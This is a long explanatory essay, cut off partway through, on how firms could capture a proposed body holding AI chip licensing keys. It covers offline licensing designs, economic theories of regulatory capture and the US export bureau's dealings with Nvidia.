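# Regulatory capture of the bodies that would hold AI chip licensing keys

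## What a key-holding body for AI chips would do

A key-holding body for AI chips is a proposed organisation that would decide who may use the most powerful AI hardware. AI chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Each chip would work only while it held a valid digital licence, and the body would control the licensing key, the secret number that makes a licence valid. The body could be a government agency, an international organisation or an industry consortium. Nobody has set one up. Researchers have described in some detail how the licences might work, but have said much less about the institution that would grant them.

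The idea comes from compute governance, which looks for ways to regulate AI through the computing power it uses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains the appeal. Anyone can copy and share data and algorithms, whereas chips are physical objects, and a few companies dominate their supply: Nvidia in design, TSMC in manufacturing, and ASML and some others in chipmaking equipment. Frontier developers, which train the most capable models, need large numbers of these chips, for instance more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Whoever could switch the chips on and off would have considerable power over a small group of wealthy firms, which would have good reason to seek influence over the decision.

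### How an offline licence works

Chip licensing is one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a function in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device) that helps verify or enforce rules on how people use the chip. Two research teams, one of them at the US policy institute RAND, outlined the idea in January 2024 under the name "offline licensing". Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, then worked out a minimal version that chipmakers could deliver as a firmware update, perhaps even to chips already sold. The licensing is "offline" because the licence is a small file that the owner can load onto a chip with no internet connection.

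The scheme uses digital signatures. The key-holding body generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. The body uses the private key, which is the licensing key, to compute a signature for each licence. A chip uses the public key to check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the licence since it was signed. The chip accepts the licence only if this check succeeds. The public key cannot be used to produce signatures.

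In Petrie's design the process runs like this:

1. Every chip has a unique device number, in memory that is very hard to alter.
2. The owner reads off the numbers of its chips and sends them to the body with a request for licences. A web portal would do, or even email. The body may also ask who the owner is, where the chips are and what they are for.
3. The body decides whether this owner may use these chips.
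4. If the answer is yes, the body writes a licence for each chip, with the device number, a licence number and an allowance of computing, and signs it with the licensing key.
5. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence in its memory and tests it. The device number must be the chip's own, the licence number must be higher than any that the chip has used before, the allowance must be a sensible figure, and the signature must match the body's public key, which sits in the firmware.
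6. The chip records the licence as used, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down.
7. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks of a chip's internal clock, because they are the closest stand-in for time in use and every AI chip can count them. An allowance of A cycles lasts A/f seconds on a chip that runs at f cycles a second. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which last a little under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

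The licences can only be so short, because the chip has to keep a permanent record of each one it has used. Petrie guesses that current chips may have enough spare secure memory to record only tens or hundreds of licences over a lifetime. A chip with room for 100 licences and a working life of five years would need licences that last 18 days on average. Petrie also sketches a variant in which the chip produces a fresh request each time it starts and waits for a signed answer. This removes the limit, but makes every restart depend on a prompt reply from the body.

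A chip need not stop completely when its license expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty such mechanisms, reports that in RAND's version an unlicensed chip would fall back to 1% of its normal performance. For a company in the middle of training a large model, that would be little different from a complete stop.

### The powers that come with the keys

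The body decides whether to issue a licence, how much computing each licence allows, and how many licences an owner receives at once. Renewal sets this arrangement apart from ordinary trade controls. A government that approves a sale of chips decides once and has little control over them afterwards, whereas a body that renews licences decides again every few weeks about equipment the owner has already bought, installed and come to depend on.

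The body does not have to act to stop a chip. If it rejects a licence request, mislays it or does not answer, the chip stops when its remaining licensed use runs out. Petrie suggests that a regulator could stop licensing chips it found missing during an inspection, and could hold back licences more widely if a frontier model showed very dangerous capabilities. How quickly a refusal takes effect depends on how many licences owners already hold. Chips with a week's supply would stop after a week of use, but a year's supply would make refusal little use in an emergency. Petrie treats the size of this supply as a trade-off between the burden on owners and the ability to halt chips in a crisis. Because it is a technical setting, companies could also press a regulator to relax it without much public notice.

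Whoever controls the firmware can change the rules that the chip enforces. Petrie's minimal design has only one rule, that the chip needs a valid licence, but a later update could add finer controls. Petrie and colleagues also have a more ambitious design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Ansari says it would place a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor all instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. The processor could produce verifiable records of how much computing a training run used, on what data and with what techniques. The more such a processor can enforce, the more a firm stands to gain from influencing the rules.

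The firmware also determines whose licences a chip accepts. A chip identifies the key-holding body only by the public key in its firmware, so new firmware with a different public key would transfer the licensing power to whoever held the matching private key. The body might have good reason to make this change, for example if it replaced its own key or a successor agency took over. But in Petrie's design the chip accepts only firmware that the chipmaker has signed, so the chipmaker would keep final control over both the rules and the keys, even if it never held the licensing key. A law could require the chipmaker to sign only firmware that the body had approved, and the body would then need engineers who could read and assess it.

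Ansari describes another of Petrie's designs, which avoids this dependence. It spreads the licence check over thousands of small circuits across the chip, and the manufacturer fixes the public keys in read-only memory at the factory. Fixed keys would prevent anyone from quietly transferring control of the chip later, but a bad choice of key holder could not be corrected until new chips had replaced the old ones.

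Petrie would also have chipmakers distribute finished licences from servers they already run, so that the regulator would not have to maintain much technical infrastructure. Since the chipmaker could not sign a licence, it could not approve one by accident. Petrie recommends that auditors and researchers with no ties to the chipmakers examine the design, because the companies may prioritise low cost and avoiding disruption to their customers.

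### Who would hold the keys

Petrie leaves the choice of holder open, but thinks it should probably not be the chipmakers, because they have a conflict of interest. A company might grant licences simply to avoid the bad publicity of denying them. Chipmakers do have commercial uses for this kind of control, however. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought Nvidia's gaming chips in bulk and linked them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. A check in the hardware would help Nvidia keep its cheaper products out of that market. Intel On Demand already locks and unlocks features of Intel's processors, and Ansari reports that the RAND researchers likened offline licensing to it. At least one chipmaker thus already holds keys to its customers' hardware, though using such keys for a public purpose would be new.

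In the United States, the obvious public body to hold the keys is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of AI chips. Petrie wrote the 2024 design to support the export controls that BIS administers, and BIS had asked for technical proposals of this kind. But Petrie refers only to the "appropriate regulator" and does not name BIS as the holder.

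A consortium of companies could also hold the keys. Ansari considers four settings in which governments or firms might use hardware mechanisms: domestic regulation, agreements between two states, multilateral treaties and industry self-regulation. Companies in other industries already manage shared cryptographic keys. A consortium would leave the licensing decision with firms that make the chips or need the licences.

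Several authors would rather divide the power among governments. Under the FlexHEG proposal, as Ansari summarises it, an operating licence would need approval from all or a majority of a defined set of governments. Ansari groups this with two other schemes in which a large training run could begin only after every required party had signed, and compares them with the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Petrie's 2024 design could work similarly, by requiring signatures on each licence from several regulators or from, say, two-thirds of an approved list.

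The number of signatures a licence requires affects how hard it would be to capture such a body, either to obtain licences or to block them. Suppose n governments each hold a key and a licence needs k signatures. A company must then win over k governments to get a licence, and n − k + 1 to deny one to a rival. With nine governments and a two-thirds rule, those numbers are six and four. Under unanimity they are nine and one, so a single government under a company's influence could shut down any chip owner in the scheme as its licences ran out. Only a bare majority, at five and five, makes the two equally difficult, so joint control generally protects better against lax licensing than against obstruction.

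*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal, a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set amount of computing worldwide. Its technical tools include offline licensing and built-in caps on how much a chip may compute, supported by export controls, production limits and a global chip registry. The system is modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and their inspection agencies. The paper also calls on chipmakers and AI companies to start planning the system with governments now. This is practical, because the companies have the engineering knowledge, but it would also let the future licence holders take part while governments were still writing the rules.

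None of the joint schemes is close to use. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, the lowest of four grades, because no prototype exists. Nobody has settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, or what should happen when a signatory does not respond. The last gap is serious because a missing response would stop the chip. Ansari objects to remote disablement of chips mainly on political grounds, because it would create a single point of leverage that many states would find unacceptable. Researchers have suggested spreading the authority over several independent jurisdictions, but have not designed this in detail.

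### Where things stand in December 2026

Estimates of how soon the hardware could be ready vary. In 2024 Petrie thought that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, and that existing chips might support licensing within a year. Nvidia's public documentation implied that the H100 already had the most important security features. Ansari, writing in April 2026, rates as near-term only licensing that builds on the security features of chips now on sale. Licensing that could withstand a hostile state with physical access to the chips still needs research. Petrie and Ansari apply different standards, since Petrie accepts that a firmware version would not be fully secure and wants it as a first step. For a full implementation, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough of the chips in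 use had the mechanism.

Under US law, by contrast, an export licence is permission from BIS for a sale. The chip does not check it, and it has no effect on what the chip does after delivery. The bills now before Congress stay within this older system.

Lawmakers want to attach three of them to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On November 10, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still described the three measures as candidates for inclusion. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time, according to a Politico report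 quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the bills, and Scott's was the last approval needed. As of December 4, the combined package had not been released, and none of the three bills was law.

The AI OVERWATCH Act concerns export approval. As Faisal describes it, the act would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act covers chip factory equipment.

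The Chip Security Act comes closest to a hardware-enabled mechanism because it would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. In that version, a "chip security mechanism" may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits can count as one. Commerce would choose the mechanism and have up to a year after enactment to require it. The mechanism must show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, but it does not have to be able to turn the chip off, and the bill creates no licensing keys. The bill also gives Commerce broad discretion, which it could use to demand very little.

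Nvidia has moved ahead of the legislation. It had privately told one of the bill's backers that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Fleet Intelligence is not a licensing system, but if BIS came to rely on it, the regulator would be using a tool supplied by Nvidia to learn where Nvidia's chips are.

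### Regulatory capture and its four routes

O'Gara and colleagues favour public oversight of AI computing partly because they think government bodies are more likely to pursue safety free of commercial influence. They may be right, but the cryptography does nothing to prevent such influence, because a valid signature proves that the key-holding body approved a licence without showing its reasons.

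Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's own actions redirect its regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. A regulator is not captured if it makes an honest mistake, sides with a company because the company is right, or gives way to a government acting for its own reasons. Capture does not require bribery. An industry could influence a key-holding body through the body's staff, if officials came from the chipmakers and frontier developers or hoped to work for them later. It could also use its expertise, if the body had to rely on those firms to explain what the firmware does or what a training run is for, or its money, if fees from licence holders funded the body's work. Firms could also appeal to the ministers, presidents and legislators who appoint the body's leaders, set its budget and can overrule its decisions.

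## What chipmakers and frontier developers would want from the body

A company will try to influence a regulator if a different decision would be worth more to it than the effort would cost. Economists have built most of the theory of regulatory capture on that comparison. Lawyers and political scientists have added forms of influence that involve no payment. Both kinds of influence matter for a body that holds licensing keys, because its decisions would be worth a great deal to a few companies, which would not all want the same ones.

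### Concentrated gains and diffuse costs

*The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the best-known account. It argues that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit. Stigler thought an industry could want four things from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Most industries would rather have control over entry than cash, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. His example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost the country $5 billion a year or more. Cash of $2.5 billion would have pleased the industry just as well, but refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

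Voters put up with this because each of them loses very little. Suppose a rule gives five companies $20 million each and costs 100 million people $2 each. The public loses twice what the companies gain, but each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon studying the rule to save $2. Political parties need votes and money, and the companies can help with both. In Stigler's account, a politician who refuses favours to ten industries turns all of them into determined opponents, and few voters are grateful enough to make up for it.

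A chip licence is a direct form of entry control. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not allowed any new trunk line since its creation in 1938. A key-holding body could similarly keep out new AI companies, since a company without licences could not train a model on its own chips.

Stigler had thin evidence for his theory that industries usually get the regulation they want. He found that in the early 1930s US states allowed heavier trucks where railway journeys were longer, and he reasoned that railways on long routes had less to fear from trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, give another possible explanation. Thinly populated states have long railway journeys, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. They also point to two developments that don't fit the theory: the United States deregulated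 airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas within about a decade of Stigler's article, and it adopted new environmental and consumer rules over industry's objections.

The economist Sam Peltzman explained in 1976 why capture is usually partial. As Carrigan and Coglianese summarise his model, a regulator faces demands from consumers as well as industry and looks for the outcome that brings it the most political support. Each concession to the industry wins some support from it and loses some elsewhere. The regulator stops conceding when the next concession would lose as much support as it gained.

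Peltzman's reasoning suggests that a chip licensing body would loosen its rules gradually. If it lengthened its licences from one week to one month, chip owners would be grateful and few other people would notice. Ten-year licences would make the scheme pointless and attract opponents, so the body would probably settle somewhere in between. The industry should win the most concessions on technical settings that outsiders find hard to follow, because the regulator would lose little support by giving way there.

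Economists have largely accepted this weaker version of the theory. ProMarket (2021), a publication on the politics of markets, describes how Stigler's strong form soon gave way to a view in which many interests compete and negotiate. The surviving claim is that regulators will always hear from the industry, while any other group has to organise before it can apply pressure.

### What it takes to keep an agency honest

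Stigler wrote little about the difference between legislators and the officials who work for them. Officials usually know more about the industry than legislators do, and they can withhold what they know. Laffont and Tirole modeled this problem mathematically in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991). In their model, an agency studies a monopoly firm, and Congress sets the firm's terms but depends on the agency for information.

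The firm's costs are either low or high, and at first only the firm knows which. A low-cost firm can pose as a high-cost one, work less hard and keep the difference as extra profit, R. Sometimes the agency finds proof that costs are low. If it passes the proof to Congress, the firm loses R. The agency cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it has found and report that it found nothing.

Congress therefore offers the agency a reward, b, for producing the proof. To buy the agency's silence, the firm must make up for the lost reward with favours worth at least b to the agency. Favours are wasteful, however. A bribe carries a risk of prosecution, and an official may value an expensive dinner at less than its price. Laffont and Tirole capture this by assuming that a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ is greater than zero. Silence then costs the firm at least (1 +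 λ)b, and the agency reports honestly if

(1 + λ)b ≥ R, or equivalently b ≥ R/(1 + λ).

If the firm stands to lose $10 million and must spend $5 to deliver $1 of benefit, so that λ is 4, the reward for honesty has to be at least $2 million. Few public bodies could pay that. Under the formula, two other remedies are to make favours more costly to deliver (a higher λ) or to reduce what the firm has at stake (a lower R). In the model, Congress gives up some efficiency to lower R somewhat. It demands less cost-cutting from a firm whose costs it cannot verify, so a low-cost firm has less to gain by posing as a high-cost one.

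Laffont and Tirole think cash bribes are uncommon and the hope of a later job in the industry is more pervasive. They also list personal friendships, a firm's willingness not to criticise the agency in public, and campaign contributions to politicians with influence over the agency. Such contributions can influence officials who would never accept anything for themselves.

A job offer may even work better than a bribe. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that hiring happens in public. When a firm gives good jobs to lenient former officials, those still in office can see that it rewards leniency, which they could not learn from a hidden payment. In the paper's model, banning these jobs altogether is usually less efficient than allowing or forbidding the move according to what the official reported.

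A key-holding body would have plenty of evidence it could hide. Its engineers might discover a flaw that let chips run without a licence, or its inspectors might find that some of a customer's chips had disappeared. Laffont and Tirole's model fits these cases well. It fits less well if an official invents a reason to refuse a rival's licence, because the agency in the model can only conceal evidence. They also assume that Congress wants what is best for society, which they admit is an oversimplification. If a chipmaker had already won over the politicians above the body, rewarding honest reporting would do little good, since those politicians might prefer not to receive the reports.

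### The cost of one day without a licence

A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of R for a frontier developer. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips and its licences run out because an official has not approved the next batch. The rent that a chip could earn is a simple measure of what its time is worth. Rents vary with the chip and the contract, so take $2 an hour purely as an illustration. One day's stoppage would then cost

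100,000 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $4.8 million.

If the official earns, say, $200,000 a year, the company loses 24 years of the official's pay in a day. At $4 an hour and a salary of $150,000, it would lose 64 years of pay. The ratio is large for any plausible hourly rate and salary because there are so many chips. At the original $2 an hour, an 18-day refusal would cost the company $86.4 million. Eighteen days is the average length of a licence in one of Petrie's cases.

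Under Laffont and Tirole's condition, with R at $4.8 million, a bonus of one year's pay would keep the official honest only if 1 + λ were at least 24. Every $24 that the company spent on favours would then be worth no more than $1 to the official. Strict rules might make gifts that inefficient, but probably not jobs, because a company that hires a former official also gets an employee's work for the money.

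It would be more practical to lower the stakes of each decision. The body could give owners a few days' reserve of licences, so that a late approval didn't stop their chips, or it could require several officials to agree to a refusal. But a reserve would also delay any shutdown the body ordered.

The rental figure only approximates the company's loss. A cloud company that lost its tenants for a day would be out less than the rent, because it would save some electricity. A developer in the middle of a training run might lose far more than the rent, because its competitors would carry on and any replacement chips would need licences too. But a company that expected to win a quick appeal would have little reason to do anything improper.

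The comparison puts a rough ceiling on what the company could sensibly spend to avoid one lost day. It doesn't show that the official would accept a favour. Carrigan and Coglianese mention research in which public officials care about their agency's mission as well as their own gain. Economic models of capture mostly leave out this concern for the mission.

Suppose that an improper renewal did the public $48 million of harm, ten times what the company would have lost without it. Spread evenly over about 340 million US residents, that is 14 cents each. This is a severe form of Stigler's problem, but the comparison with oil quotas is limited because some of the harms that chip licensing is meant to prevent are unlikely but extremely large. People who would ignore a loss of 14 cents might well organise against a small chance of disaster.

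### Influence through information and outlook

A firm can also influence a regulator by sending it more information than it can handle. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that US law does almost nothing to filter the information that reaches agencies and encourages participants to supply too much. In a 2011 article under the same title, Wagner adds that some of the legal doctrines behind this began as attempts to make government more open. An agency that has to deal with everything it receives can be overwhelmed by the participants who send the most. Groups with small staffs cannot keep up with the technical detail, so the agency may hear little from them on the points that matter.

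A key-holding body would be especially exposed to regulatory capture. A company with 100,000 chips and 18-day licences would need about two million licences a year. Staff could not examine each one, so software would have to approve nearly all of them under general rules. Companies would therefore gain much more from influence over those rules, and over the reports they file to satisfy them, than from influence over a single licence.

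The evidence from AI policy so far gives Wagner's theory only limited support. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. They conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of information capture.

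Their result doesn't rule out other channels of influence. The comparison holds length constant, so it measures how densely a comment cites evidence, and long documents with few citations can still overwhelm a regulator. Companies also meet officials in private and give them technical data that never enters a public file. Decisions on individual chip licences would probably rely on confidential applications, to which universities and campaign groups could not add evidence. Tran and colleagues also describe earlier work on how AI companies shape research before it reaches regulators, by controlling data and computing power, funding academics and sponsoring their events.

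Comments can still affect final rules. Tran and colleagues cite research by Susan Yackee and others that found well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on those rules. But they also cite a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them.

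Cultural capture works more slowly. James Kwak, a legal scholar, uses the term for influence through shared assumptions and vocabulary. Carpenter and Moss (2014), whose book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* includes Kwak's chapter, explain that officials who deal with an industry every day may begin to think like the people in it and struggle to imagine another approach, without being fully aware of the change. Engstrom (2013) contrasts this "creeping colonization of ideas" with the classic theory, which attributes capture to unequal stakes and unequal ability to organise.

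The idea of regulatory capture is older than the term. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to lean towards "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. An AI chip regulator could develop a similar bias if most of its engineers had trained at chipmakers and everyone they met at work regarded an interrupted training run as the worst thing that could happen. They might then pay attention to the harm caused by every delay but give little thought to the harm caused by granting a licence they should have refused.

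### How the companies' interests differ

Companies that depend on AI chips make money in different ways, so they would want different things from a key-holding body. The table lists what four kinds of company would probably want, based on their commercial positions. Individual firms might differ, for example because their leaders worry about the dangers of AI.

| Company | Its own licences | The technical design | Rules for others |
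|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Plenty for its customers, with few delays | Cheap, and close to what its chips can already do | A design that rival chipmakers find hard to match |
| Established frontier developer | Certain renewal and a large reserve | Little inspection of its models and data | Demanding conditions for newcomers |
| Cloud company | Licences that stay valid whoever rents the chips | Little monitoring of tenants | Equal duties for competing clouds |
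| AI start-up | Low fees and simple forms, or an exemption | No large fixed costs | Heavier duties for the biggest developers |

A chipmaker earns money when customers buy chips, so it has reason to want generous licensing. But it could also benefit from a demanding specification if its own products already met most of the requirements, as Nvidia's H100 may. A smaller chipmaker would then have to catch up before it could sell anything. That would give Nvidia some control over who enters the market, even if it never asked the body to refuse a rival's licence.

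An established developer would be in a similar position relative to start-ups. It could spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over a large business, and it might persuade the body to exempt models or data centres that existed before the rules. Carrigan and Coglianese note that such exemptions always raise the relative costs of new entrants. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Partly for this reason, he prefers general law to new rules for each technology. His argument uses the same reasoning about concentrated benefits as Stigler's.

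The companies' interests in who can enter the market would partly cancel out. Start-ups would have some wealthy allies in chipmakers and cloud companies, which want more customers and so would oppose an established developer that wanted to keep newcomers out. Stigler observed that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market, so start-ups might also do better than their size suggests. Under the oil import scheme, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%.

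The companies' interests would align on renewal. Every company in the table would like longer licences and larger reserves, and none would gain commercially from the body being able to stop that company's chips quickly. Unless someone outside the industry argued for shorter licences and smaller reserves, the body would face pressure only from the companies' side.

Companies with opposed interests can still make capture worse together. Laffont and Tirole show this with a polluting firm and local residents who want it to produce less. When Congress lacks proof of the firm's costs, it orders less output from a high-cost firm. The residents therefore gain if the agency hides evidence of high costs, while the firm gains if it hides evidence of low costs. Because both sides can benefit from hidden evidence, the firm's profit in the model rises when the residents are better organised.

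If the body's engineers found a serious flaw in the licence check, the chipmaker and the developers might similarly agree that it should stay secret, even if they disagreed about every other rule. The chipmaker would want to avoid an expensive repair, and the developers would want to avoid switching off their chips during the repair. People outside the industry would want to know about the flaw, but they would not know to ask about it.

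Laffont and Tirole's result about the residents depends on the firm being indispensable. If Congress can close a high-cost firm, a low-cost firm gains nothing by posing as one, and its extra profit disappears. A key-holding body could borrow this idea by refusing a licence until the applicant proved that its chips and firmware met the standard, so that missing evidence counted against the applicant. This rule would be hard to apply to the largest chip owners if the government depended on their services.

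### When influence becomes capture

A company that wants something from a regulator, and then gets it, has not necessarily captured the regulator. Carpenter and Moss say that anyone who alleges capture should be able to do three things:

- state what the public interest requires, in terms definite enough that evidence or argument could prove the statement wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
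- show that the industry deliberately acted to bring about the move, and that its action was effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Carpenter and Moss think that capture is diagnosed too often because most accusations don't show that the industry brought about its gain. Stigler believed that one could infer a regulation's purpose from its effects, so if an industry gained, it had presumably arranged to. But the economist Roger Noll pointed out that nearly every regulation makes somebody better off, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. The gain may be a side effect of a rule that serves the public, or the result of a mistake. Carpenter and Moss compare a regulator's friendly contacts with industry to a quarrel between a father and son shortly before the father's murder, which makes the son a suspect but isn't enough to convict him.

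Even famous cases fall short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. Olney's letter, often quoted as proof that the railways captured their regulator, records only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting the standard, but even there they find that proof of industry action is elusive. They admit that such a demanding test may miss some real capture. Cultural capture must be the hardest kind to establish, since there may be no written plan to change how officials think.

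Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common and that it usually calls for repair. Critics who see regulators as either pure or captured tend to recommend abolition whether the capture is weak or strong.

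Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for cases where firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, and contrast it with the older idea of capture, in which firms use regulation to keep out new competitors. A key-holding body could suffer from both at once. Chipmakers and cloud companies would mostly push for weaker rules, whereas an established developer might want weak rules for itself and strict ones for newcomers. A count of licences granted and refused would not reveal the developer's influence, because refusals that protected it from competition could make the body look strict.

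Suppose the body extends its licences from 18 days to a year after several meetings with a frontier developer. The change suits the developer, but it could also have an innocent reason. The body's engineers may have found that older chips were running out of room to record licences. To tell whether this was capture, an investigator would need a record of who proposed the change and what evidence they gave. They would also need a public standard to measure it against, such as a legal requirement that the body be able to stop any licensed chip within 30 days. Without such a standard, the developer and its critics could argue indefinitely over whether a year was too long.

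## The US chip export licensing office and Nvidia

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the closest existing equivalent to a body that would hold AI chip licensing keys. It licenses exports of AI chips and investigates foreign buyers that may be passing them on to China. In autumn 2026, reporters and members of Congress began asking how BIS had handled a smuggling inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer. Much of the story comes from unnamed current and former officials, so parts of it may be wrong, but it is the best evidence so far of how a chipmaker deals with the office that controls its exports.

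### How BIS decides on a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of products with both civilian and military uses, and BIS does most of this work. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets out how an application moves through the government:

1. The exporter tells BIS what it wants to sell, to whom and for what purpose. A licensing officer checks the application and normally has nine days to refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.
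2. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If a department does not reply, BIS assumes that it has no objection.
3. If the departments disagree, their officials meet in the Operating Committee. The chair comes from Commerce, listens to the others and then decides alone.
4. A department that dislikes the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries decide by majority vote.
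5. A further appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, a group of cabinet secretaries under the commerce secretary, which also votes.
6. The last appeal is to the president.

The order allows 90 days for all of this. Career staff do most of the work until a department appeals, and then political appointees take over. Only a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, may sign the appeal. An engineer at the Defense Department who thinks Commerce is about to approve a dangerous sale therefore has to persuade a political superior to appeal. A company seeking a disputed licence needs Commerce to support it and the appointees in the other three departments not to pursue the dispute.

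The president can also change the policy that licensing officers apply, without having to overrule any of them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the government taking a share of the revenue. The following month BIS changed its rules so that officers would judge such applications case by case instead of starting from a presumption of refusal.

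Outsiders have few ways to check BIS's decisions. The 2018 act exempts the bureau from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which usually requires other US agencies to invite comments on new rules and defend them in court. BIS often invites comments anyway. The 2018 act also keeps licence applications confidential, so a researcher could not look up whether Nvidia's applications did better than those of a smaller chipmaker.

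The bureau also has enforcement agents, who investigate suspected violations and inspect foreign buyers. It can impose fines, while the Justice Department prosecutes crimes. An interdepartmental committee can put a foreign company on the Entity List, a blacklist that makes it very hard for the company to buy American technology. One political appointee, the under secretary for industry and security, runs both licensing and enforcement. Jeffrey Kessler, whom Trump nominated, holds the post and reports to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

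Enforcement matters because many sales never reach a licensing officer. Under the rules of 2024 and 2025, a company could generally ship AI chips to Singapore without a licence, unless the buyer or its parent had its headquarters in China or another restricted country. When no licence was required, BIS would examine the buyer only if something made the agency suspicious.

### A small bureau and a very large company

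Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and $235 million for 2026. The bureau's roughly 600 employees deal with AI chips and many other goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Nvidia's revenue was $130.5 billion in its financial year to January 2025 and about $216 billion the year after. At the later rate, the company takes in the bureau's annual budget in less than ten hours. The budget grew by 23% from one year to the next, and Nvidia's revenue grew by 65%.

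The bureau has especially few staff where smuggling is most likely. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

Nvidia spends little on lobbying relative to its sales. It disclosed about $640,000 of federal lobbying for 2024 and a few million dollars for 2025. These sums are a poor guide to its influence, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been able to speak directly with the president at almost no cost. Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe*, describes Huang as particularly close to Trump and says he used this position to argue for looser limits on sales to China.

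BIS has also had problems with no obvious link to Nvidia. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of licence applications were stuck because turmoil had nearly paralysed the bureau, and that experienced staff were leaving. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), some former officials complained of "chaos" and "micromanaging" during Lutnick's time as secretary, and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. An agency in that condition might fail to pursue a smuggling case without any company asking it to. The backlog also hurt exporters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the delays were a favour to industry.

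### The Megaspeed inquiry

Trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) show that, from June 2024 to February 2026, Megaspeed's purchases of hardware with Nvidia technology inside came to at least $4.8 billion. That is about twenty times what BIS spends in a year.

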